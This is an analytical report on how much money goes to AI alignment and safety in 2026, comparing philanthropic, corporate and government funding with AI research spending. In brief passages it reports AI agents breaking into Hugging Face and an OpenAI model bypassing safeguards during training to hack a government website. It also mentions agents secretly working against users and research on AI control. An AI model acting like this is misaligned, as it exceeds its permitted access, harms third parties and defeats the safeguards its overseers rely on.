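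The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, began in 2023 with a promise of more than $10 million. It has distributed most of that money and appears to be winding down.

Forecasts can also be too low. SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons raised the forecast for its first round from $15–25 million to about $45 million, but by 1 November it had not published a list of grantees. Errors in either direction make hiring harder, because an organisation must commit to salaries before it knows how much money it will receive.

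### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could become the field's second-largest funder, but it has not yet paid out most of the money it has promised. Beyond its $25 billion commitment, it had announced seven specific commitments worth $815 million by late September 2026. By then it had paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the $815 million and less than 1% of the $25 billion. Its goal of $1 billion within a year counts approved agreements, so it could meet the goal before paying all the money.

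AI safety will get only part of this. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers protection against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme. Even if it awards $250 million in 2026, as Manifund estimates, the amount for alignment could be much smaller.

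Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the programme, co-founded OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends largely on OpenAI's value. The foundation has published no way for AI safety researchers to apply. An organisation that wants to depend less on Coefficient can't yet count on the foundation as a substitute, and one that examines OpenAI's models may have reasons not to want the foundation's money.

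### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

The pledges from Anthropic are larger still. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that offer price, the co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion. If they gave away a tenth of that amount each year, and a tenth of those donations went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

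The value of the promise changes with the share price. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation at the time. At the opening price on the first day of trading, it would have been about $150 billion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported in Sweden that the shares had fallen below $83 within five days. Over those five days, the promise's value fell by many times the field's annual budget.

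The terms of the pledge also let the founders withdraw it, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell their shares, while most other existing holders may have to wait up to 180 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so some donations could come sooner. At least one co-founder planned to give within weeks, according to KSL. KSL also cites Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

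Anthropic has also promised to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it will own outright. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. The fund might donate to nonprofits, give money directly to groups of people, or respond to AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic has ruled out using its equity for lobbying or political giving, but has not reserved any of it for alignment research.

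Anthropic has a matching programme that contributes up to three shares for each share an employee pledges to charity. About half of its employees take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says the founders' pledge, the new fund and the matching programme will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. At the fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion, which counts shares not yet issued, that would be about $300 billion.

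AI safety is likely to benefit from this money because of employees' links to effective altruism. More than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, a charity connected with the movement. But much of the money could go to other causes, since the movement also supports global health and animal welfare. Berger says Coefficient has "basically no idea" how large it will become, because the Anthropic donors will each make their own choices.

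New donors would not necessarily make the field less dependent on Coefficient. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy, along with the OpenAI Foundation. If many of the new donors follow its advice, the money will come from more people while the same grantmakers decide where it goes. That would protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna lost their fortune or changed their priorities, but not if Coefficient's staff misjudged a project.

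### Whether funders can stay independent of AI companies

Money from AI shares could compromise the people who examine AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked together on OpenAI's premises for six days. Redwood depends on philanthropy for such work, and its future donors may own shares in OpenAI or its competitors.

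A fall in AI valuations would then reduce the budget for scrutiny. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that this would happen just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. The budget would shrink for any funder that holds mainly AI shares. It is less certain that the case for scrutiny would grow stronger at the same time, because a crash could also slow the development of new models. But models already in use would still need testing, and companies short of money might cut their own safety teams.

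Donors could also influence research without giving instructions. A grantee that expects money from Anthropic's staff might avoid criticising Anthropic or choose to study a competitor. The personal connections between funders and Anthropic are close. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer, a publication that reported on the employees' plans, disclosed that Coefficient was its main funder. These connections give outsiders a reason to ask whether anyone has changed a finding or a grant because of them, but they don't prove that anyone has.

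Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argues that philanthropy has to fill a gap because companies should not regulate themselves, and governments move more slowly and have struggled to keep staff at their AI safety institutes. The people philanthropy trains could later work for regulators. This is a good argument for funding outside scrutiny now, but it does not establish who should fund it.

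Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to remove their own financial interest. They own no stake in OpenAI, and in early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million by that November, into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna said the move would direct any large return to philanthropy and dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The couple can no longer profit personally from those shares, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still increase the money available for their causes.

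In October 2026, Coefficient adopted a stricter rule for new investments. It and Good Ventures sometimes support for-profit AI safety and biosecurity companies by buying shares. By default, they will now donate those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity to which Coefficient had awarded $212 million in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Any gain will pay for malaria prevention, so Coefficient's AI policy grants can't increase the value of its own holdings. The charity says Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, though the shares' future value is unknown.

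The rule covers Coefficient's own portfolio, though the words "by default" allow exceptions. It does not stop Coefficient from advising donors who became rich from AI shares. If Anthropic's staff become major donors, their interests will matter more than any shares Coefficient might have kept.

The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It pools contributions from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. This better protects its grantees from conflicts of interest and the loss of any one donor, but the refusal also excludes the largest expected source of new money. Its target of $100 million for 2026 is a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit.

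## What AI companies and governments spend on alignment

Philanthropic funders publish at least some of their grants, but no frontier AI company appears to publish an alignment budget. Outsiders have estimated company spending from staff numbers, the compute OpenAI promised its safety researchers, and companies' published research. None of these methods gives a reliable total for 2026. Government programmes and company grants to outside researchers are easier to trace, although some of the same money appears in both.

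### Estimating from staff numbers

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams at four companies would together cost $32 million a year if they were nonprofits. McAleese multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30% to a salary, and an employer also pays for offices, travel and compute. Tax returns showed that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, so he chose two as a rule of thumb.

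The table gives his inputs. The fifth column checks his result by multiplying the middle of each team's range by the cost per person.

| Company | All employees | Safety team | Cost per person | Mid-range team × cost | McAleese's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $400,000 | $5.0m | $1.6m–15m |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $600,000 | $7.5m | $2.9m–20m |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $600,000 | $15.0m | $6.2m–32m |
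| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $300,000 | $3.0m | $1.2m–5.5m |
| **Total** | **3,175** | **25–95** | | **$30.5m** | **$19m–54m** |

Anthropic accounts for about half the total, although it had only 5% of the employees. The estimated cost per person there also looks slightly low. McAleese put Anthropic's median salary at $360,000, and doubling that to get a cost of $720,000 per person would add $3 million to the total.

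The total depends most on the size of the safety teams. It is $12.5 million with the smallest teams in the table and $48.5 million with the largest, nearly four times as much. The allowance for other costs has a smaller effect. With team sizes at the middle of their ranges, the total is $24 million using the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio and $50 million using Redwood's, about twice as much. The employee totals come from LinkedIn, but the team sizes are McAleese's own estimates.

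His overall range is also narrower than the companies' separate ranges, which total $12 million to $73 million. That makes sense if his errors are unrelated, because an overestimate for one company would tend to offset an underestimate for another. But if he undercounted every team for the same reason, the errors would add up.

McAleese may have undercounted OpenAI's safety staff. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that one OpenAI safety team had about 25 people in May 2024, more than McAleese's upper limit for the whole company. At $600,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, double the figure in the table. The team may have grown after McAleese made his estimate, but OpenAI also had safety researchers on other teams.

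Updating the total would require current headcounts and pay for each safety team. Without them, any estimate is very uncertain. If the companies had 300 safety staff in total, the cost would be $180 million a year at $600,000 each, or $600 million at $2 million each. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says some safety researchers could earn millions of dollars a year at large AI companies, so the higher figure is possible. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that $32 million is probably far too low for 2026.

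McAleese's estimate may also be too low because of compute. He based his allowance for costs other than pay on two nonprofits, and he warned that a company like OpenAI probably spends much more on compute than they do. A company could easily spend more on computing for a team of 25 than on the team's pay.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its members to other work.

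Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got compute through a general budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between revisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one of the six, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

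Five sources said the trouble worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the problems had existed from the start. If so, the dispute over Altman can't fully explain why the team got so little.

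The promise was also vague. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The table shows three possible readings of the 20%, each as a percentage of the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total, as a share of one year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
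| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 20% |

According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise, that is at most a tenth of what the team should have had in its first year. Under the second reading it is less than half, and under the third it could be exactly on schedule. OpenAI could therefore say that it had not broken the literal wording of its promise by May 2024, even though the team had received almost none of what it expected.

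The comparison also depends on which total the 1–2% is measured against. The promise covered only capacity that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity doubled in the following months, 1–2% of the new total would equal 2–4% of the old one. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total as capacity grew. After a tenfold expansion, a fifth of the July 2023 capacity would be 2% of the total.

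In a 2024 reply to questions from US senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it still stood. The original announcement partly supports this, because although it called the new team OpenAI's main bet, it also said many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety in general. If safety work on current products counts, OpenAI could meet the target without giving any more compute to aligning superintelligence.

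OpenAI's four-year compute pledge runs until July 2027, and no outsider can check which work the company counts towards it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's departure by emphasising rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop between safety and capabilities. When the same people work on both, it is harder to tell how much of their compute is for safety.

The dollar value of the compute depends heavily on which reading is correct. If the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 cost $500 million a year, a fifth of it each year would be worth $100 million, more than six times the $15 million cost of a 25-person team. A fifth spread over four years would be worth $25 million a year, and 1–2% would be worth $5–10 million. An estimate of company spending that leaves out most of the compute could miss most of the cost or very little of it.

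### What companies publish

Publications offer a way to compare companies without access to their financial accounts. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021, and the DeepMind papers only to 2023.

Finke gave the title of each item to an AI model, Gemini Flash, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety only if its probability for safety rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a trend line for each company to estimate how its share of safety items had changed over time.

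Anthropic's share fell sharply, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to be well ahead of the others, given its reputation, and concluded that people judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data don't establish a ranking.

Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also found that the study didn't cover a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. This omission lowers Anthropic's measured share, and it could also produce a false decline if the company has moved more of its alignment posts there over time. Finke agreed to add the blog in a later version.

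Another objection, which is harder to fix, is that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could use it, but have less reason to keep safety research secret. Publications therefore probably overstate safety's share at all three companies. DeepMind's figure is also biased in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models. Finke replied that successful capabilities results should appear after about six months, but the critic said that frontier companies seldom release them at all.

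Even a complete list of papers would be a poor guide to spending. If a company publishes ten safety papers and ten capabilities papers, the method puts safety's share at 50%, even if the capabilities work cost a hundred times as much. Finke suggested giving more weight to papers with more authors, which would better reflect staff time but still leave out compute. The study is better evidence of what the companies choose to publish than of how they divide their money.

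### The cost of pausing in 2026

In August and September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and moved staff to safety work. Both companies' models had been involved in security incidents during testing. In one case, made public in September, an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

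A pause can cost a company a lot without adding anything to its safety budget. If a company that spends $1 billion a year on compute for training left its machines idle for two weeks, it would lose about $38 million worth of computing, more than McAleese's estimate of a year's safety spending at four companies. In practice, the loss would be smaller because the company could use many of the machines to serve customers or run other experiments. It could also lose sales by releasing its next model later, although some customers would buy the model when it came out.

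Staff transfers are similarly hard to see in the accounts. If 100 engineers who each cost $600,000 a year spent two months on safety, the work would cost $10 million, but the payroll would stay the same. The company would give up the products or research the engineers would otherwise have finished. A headcount of safety teams taken after the engineers returned to their old jobs would not reflect the work.

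Only some of these safety costs belong in a total for alignment research. Engineers who repair the barriers around a test environment are doing security work, and idle machines produce no research. If researchers used the downtime to find out why a model had acted outside its limits, that work would count as alignment.

It is also unclear how much alignment funding contributed to the pauses. A company whose models have broken into other organisations' systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem, and might have done so even if no one had funded alignment research. But philanthropically funded researchers helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. If their findings led OpenAI to pause for longer or change its training, a few million dollars of grants would have affected much more company spending. Showing that would require evidence about how OpenAI made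 the decision.

### What companies give to outsiders

Companies announce their gifts to outside researchers, so these are easier to count. In December 2023 OpenAI offered universities, nonprofits, graduate students and individuals $10 million in grants for technical safety research. This was strict alignment research, on subjects including interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. By Kahn's account, OpenAI was refusing its own alignment team's requests for compute during the same period.

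The Frontier Model Forum's fund of more than $10 million also supported work outside alignment. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, seven concern biological threats, cyberattacks or other dangerous uses, and at most four concern alignment, including Apollo Research's project to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users.

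Other company programmes are of similar size. Manifund reports that Mercor, which sells the services of human experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research. The money covers researchers' hours, the cost of using AI models, and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Google DeepMind and several partners have offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of groups of interacting AI agents. The partners include a British government agency and Schmidt Sciences, so company money is again only part of the total. Schmidt Sciences had not announced any recipients by 1 November 2026.

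In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years to British researchers, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. That averages $50 million a year, more than the $32 million McAleese estimated for four companies' entire safety teams. Companies that rent out Nvidia's chips in Britain will provide the computing, which is for research on the safety and security of AI agents.

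The $250 million is the stated value of the computing. The cost to Nvidia may be lower because it makes the chips and sells them at a profit, though it may have to pay the companies that provide the service. Researchers can't use the gift to pay salaries, so it will do little for a university group with no money to hire people, though it could greatly help one that has staff but few chips.

Some of the work may fall outside alignment. NVIDIA says most of the compute will go to the wider safety and security research community and some to three named institutions. One of these, an Oxford laboratory called BOLD, develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt alongside people. Another, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI. Their work could improve safety, but it could also make AI systems more capable, so whether it counts as alignment will depend on the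 individual projects.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The full amount, about $268 million, would be slightly more than Nvidia's pledge. But the programme is for protection against biological threats, so this counts at most as AI safety, not alignment. Credits also cost a company less than their face value if it charges more for using a model than it spends running it.

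### Government programmes in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before their release and funds research. The government department responsible for it, DSIT, allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million (about $80 million) a year for the next four years, until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The planned funding was only enough to maintain existing work, and it amounted to 0.4% of the department's research budget for those four years.

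In October 2026 the government added £120 million. This would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £90 million if spread over the four years to 2029/30, or to £120 million for two years if the institute can spend it that quickly.

Most of the institute's budget can't simply be counted as alignment funding, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is a different activity. The rest of the government's package is further from alignment. It included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents get out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. These programmes would reduce the harm from AI rather than make AI systems behave as intended.

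The UK AI Security Institute funds alignment research through its Alignment Project. The first round awarded more than £27 million (about $36 million) to over 60 projects, according to the institute. Grants can be up to £1 million, and the average was about £450,000. Researchers from any discipline can apply, so the programme can also bring people into alignment from other fields.

Only part of the £27 million comes from the British government. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* and MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026). Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Adding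 the full £27 million to separate totals for companies and foundations would therefore count some money twice, though how much is unclear because most of the backers' contributions are not public.

The mixed funding could still affect what gets studied. A company that gives money to a government programme has less control over the choice of projects than one that selects its own grantees. Researchers may also find it easier to criticise a company when they don't have to ask it directly for their next grant. This independence would be weaker if the programme came to rely heavily on one company, but most of the budget comes from funders other than OpenAI.

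### Government programmes in the United States

An earlier US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme also mixed public and private money. It planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The public share therefore averaged $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $1 billion the NSF spent annually on computer science. The research covered ways to detect unexpected behaviour, make models more robust and examine how they work.

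General academic grants may support much more alignment research, depending on how broadly one defines it. McAleese put the academic contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. He settled on about $1 million for a normal year because he thought most academic AI safety groups relied on philanthropy. He raised his figure to $11 million for 2023 to account for the NSF programme, although philanthropy supplied a quarter of that programme's money.

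Government spending on alignment is hard to measure because it is often a small part of a larger programme. In 2022, for example, Britain announced £117 million for centres to train doctoral students in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one priority among several, alongside health, agriculture and defence. Counting the whole sum would greatly overstate alignment funding, but some of the students may have worked on alignment.

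AI Forge is the newest American programme. The NSF runs it with DARPA, the US defence research agency, and in cooperation with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university research on interpretability, on making models robust to attack, and on AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. The Department of War describes it as a $40 million programme. Its second call for proposals offers awards of about $1.5 million. At that size, the full $40 million would pay for around 26 one-year projects.

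These military projects are meant to make AI reliable enough for national security. That goal overlaps with alignment because military operators also need systems that do what they are told. But the projects might leave out problems that matter more for civilian use or for much more capable future systems.

DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) says that the programme should complement commercial research and make it easier for AI companies to invest in the same subjects. If that works, the programme's $40 million of public money could lead companies to spend an even larger sum. The money could also pay for research that companies would have funded anyway. This is less likely because the programme focuses on research at a stage when competitors can still share the results, and a company has less reason to pay for findings that its rivals can use.

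Universities have shown a lot of interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked possible participants for information. In late August 2026, the programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Most of the $40 million had probably not reached researchers by then, since the deadline for summaries in the second call was 6 November.

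## How large a share of AI research spending goes to alignment

Philanthropic funding for alignment in 2025 equalled between about 0.1% and more than 50% of spending on AI research, depending on what counts as AI research. The table compares this funding with four measures of AI research spending. One column uses the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed, and the other uses the roughly $566 million that, by Manifund's figures, all the main funders gave.

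| Denominator | Size in 2025 | Coefficient's $351m | All funders' $566m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | about $410bn | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| Research and development (R&D) at OpenAI and Anthropic | $23bn–30bn | 1.2–1.5% | 1.9–2.5% |
| Compute for research at OpenAI and Anthropic | $14bn–15bn | 2.3–2.4% | 3.7–3.9% |
| US National Science Foundation spending on computer science | about $1bn | 35% | 57% |

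The two middle rows come closest to what people usually mean by research spending. Both numerators cover AI safety in general but exclude the alignment work that AI companies pay for themselves. Counting only Coefficient's $157 million for technical research would reduce the shares in its column by a little more than half.

### Capital expenditure

Press reports put the four technology companies' capex at about $410 billion for 2025, and other figures support that total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at about 70%, which would bring that year's capex to about $425 billion.

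The companies' capex forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in January. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a total close to $750 billion. At the $730 billion midpoint of the companies' forecasts, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit equals 0.14% of capex, and the $1.85 billion expected from all funders equals 0.25%. Using $750 billion instead would lower both shares by less than 0.01 percentage points.

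Coefficient's share has roughly doubled in two years, from 0.07% in 2024, because its commitments grew about sixfold while capex nearly tripled. Over the same period, the dollar gap between capex and its commitments widened from about $250 billion to $729 billion. In 2026 the four companies are adding about $320 billion to their annual capex and Coefficient is adding about $650 million to its commitments, or $490 of new capex for each new dollar of alignment funding. That is less than the 2025 ratio of about $1,170 of total capex for each dollar Coefficient committed, so the share can rise even as the gap grows.

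If grantees spent each year's commitments evenly over two years, Coefficient's share would be lower, rising from 0.06% in 2025 to 0.09% in 2026. Without the uncertain increases forecast for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, all funders' combined share in 2026 would be 0.20% rather than 0.25%.

Capex is a poor measure of research spending, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used some of that to serve customers. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses.

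The four companies' capex doesn't include researchers' pay or the data centres that other companies build. Epoch AI expects AI capex worldwide to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Coefficient's share would be 0.1% of that figure, and the share of all funders would be 0.19%. These comparisons also count the full cost of a data centre in the year it is built, although the building and its chips will be used for years.

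Capex and company research budgets also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their budgets later pay for some of the data centres in the capex total. Adding the two denominators together would count part of that cost twice.

### Research and development at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to audited documents described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. People familiar with the accounts confirmed the 2025 figure as about $19 billion in the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. R&D made up 56% of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs in 2025, a total that Fortune (2026) also reported.

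Alignment funding did not clearly grow faster than these budgets. Coefficient's commitments doubled from 2024 to 2025, but OpenAI's R&D spending grew by a factor of 2.5, so the commitments fell from 2.2% of that spending to 1.8%. For technical research alone, the share rose from 0.6% to 0.8%, because that part of Coefficient's funding more than tripled. Whether the share rose or fell therefore depends on whether security and fieldbuilding count as alignment.

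Anthropic's R&D spending is harder to estimate for a full year. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, led to several reports on its finances. These reports support a high and a low estimate for 2025.

The high estimate treats almost all of Anthropic's costs as R&D. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. This implies operating costs of $12.6 billion, or $11.1 billion excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Anthropic's actual R&D spending must have been lower, since these costs also include serving customers and selling its products.

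The low estimate counts only compute. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 66% a year later. Applying those percentages to all of 2025 gives $3.8–4.8 billion. Including researchers' pay would raise the figure.

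Adding OpenAI's $19.2 billion to the lowest and highest of these figures gives the $23–30 billion in the table. Coefficient's commitments were 1.2–1.5% of that total, which is at least thirteen times their share of capex.

R&D budgets pay for more than capabilities research, including the companies' own safety teams and probably a good deal of ordinary product development. Some of OpenAI's costs were also not paid in cash. The Financial Times mentions employees' shares and computing credits from Microsoft. The figures cover only two companies. Including Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, which also spend heavily on research, would make alignment's share smaller, but their costs are difficult to separate from those of their parent companies.

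### Compute used for research

A narrower denominator covers only the computing power that companies use to develop models, not what they use to serve customers. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for services, of which it recorded $10.6 billion, or 62%, as R&D. Zitron thinks the R&D payments were most likely for training models.

The final training run of a model is only a small part of R&D compute spending. Before it, developers run many experiments to choose the model's design and data. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about 12% of R&D compute spending at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and describes OpenAI's ratio as similar. Total research spending therefore changes little if final runs are counted as production instead of research.

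Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026. If the research share stays at 62%, about $31 billion of that will go to research.

| Year | Coefficient's commitments | Share of four companies' capex | OpenAI's research compute | Commitments as a share of it |
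|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | 0.07% | about $5bn | 3.4% |
| 2025 | $351m | 0.09% | $10.6bn | 3.3% |
| 2026 | $1bn (expected) | 0.14% | about $31bn (projected) | 3.2% |

On these figures, funding from Coefficient, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has grown about as fast as OpenAI's spending on research compute. The 2026 figure is the least certain because it depends on how much of its compute OpenAI uses for research. Coefficient's commitments would equal 4% of the cost of that research compute if the share were half, and 2.9% if it were 70%. The 2025 figure for OpenAI's spending may be too low because it covers only payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI also rents compute from other suppliers.

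Anthropic's research compute has grown even faster. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, a fivefold increase. These figures include some non-research use, such as employees' everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic also runs all its work on shared machines and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

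Doubling the half-year figure and adding it to OpenAI's projected $31 billion gives about $43 billion of research compute at the two companies in 2026. Coefficient's $1 billion would be 2.3% of that, about the same share as in 2025. The share for all philanthropic funders would rise from just under 4% to 4.3%, because the smaller funders expect to grow faster than Coefficient.

Alignment funding has therefore risen relative to the technology industry's capex but hardly at all relative to research compute, probably because research at these two companies has grown faster than capex. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

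The comparison is still uneven because this denominator covers only compute, while the philanthropic money also pays for salaries, offices, training courses and policy work. A like-for-like comparison would require knowing what share of their grants alignment researchers spend on compute. If they spent a fifth, their compute would have cost about $110 million in 2025, or 0.7–0.8% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on compute for research.

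### Public funding of academic research

Alignment funding looks much larger when compared with the public money available to university researchers. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) spent roughly $1 billion on computer science, while the main philanthropic funders gave about $80 million to AI safety, or 8% as much. If NSF spending has stayed about the same, the funders' total equalled 57% of it in 2025 and should reach 185% in 2026. On that assumption, Coefficient's grants for technical research alone equalled 16% of NSF spending in 2025.

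The NSF's $1 billion is a poor measure of public funding for AI research. It covers computer science that has nothing to do with AI, such as work on databases or the theory of algorithms. But it leaves out every other country, other American agencies such as the Department of War, and the salaries that universities pay from their own budgets.

The shares would be smaller, but not small, if governments spent more on academic AI research. If governments worldwide spent $10 billion a year on it, ten times the NSF figure, philanthropic funding for AI safety would have equalled 6% of that in 2025 and would equal 19% in 2026. At $50 billion, the 2026 share would be almost 4%, about fifteen times alignment's share of the four companies' capital spending.

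Much of the philanthropic funding goes to independent nonprofits, and some pays for policy work or career support, so these percentages do not mean that universities spend 6% or 19% of their AI research money on alignment. Public programmes for alignment remain small. Even AI Forge's full $40 million, if paid out in one year, would equal only 4% of the NSF's $1 billion.

The comparison matters most to professors deciding which grants to apply for. Amazon's capital spending isn't available to them as grants, but they may be able to choose between a grant from the NSF and one from Coefficient or Schmidt Sciences.

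### The ratio of 10,000 to 1

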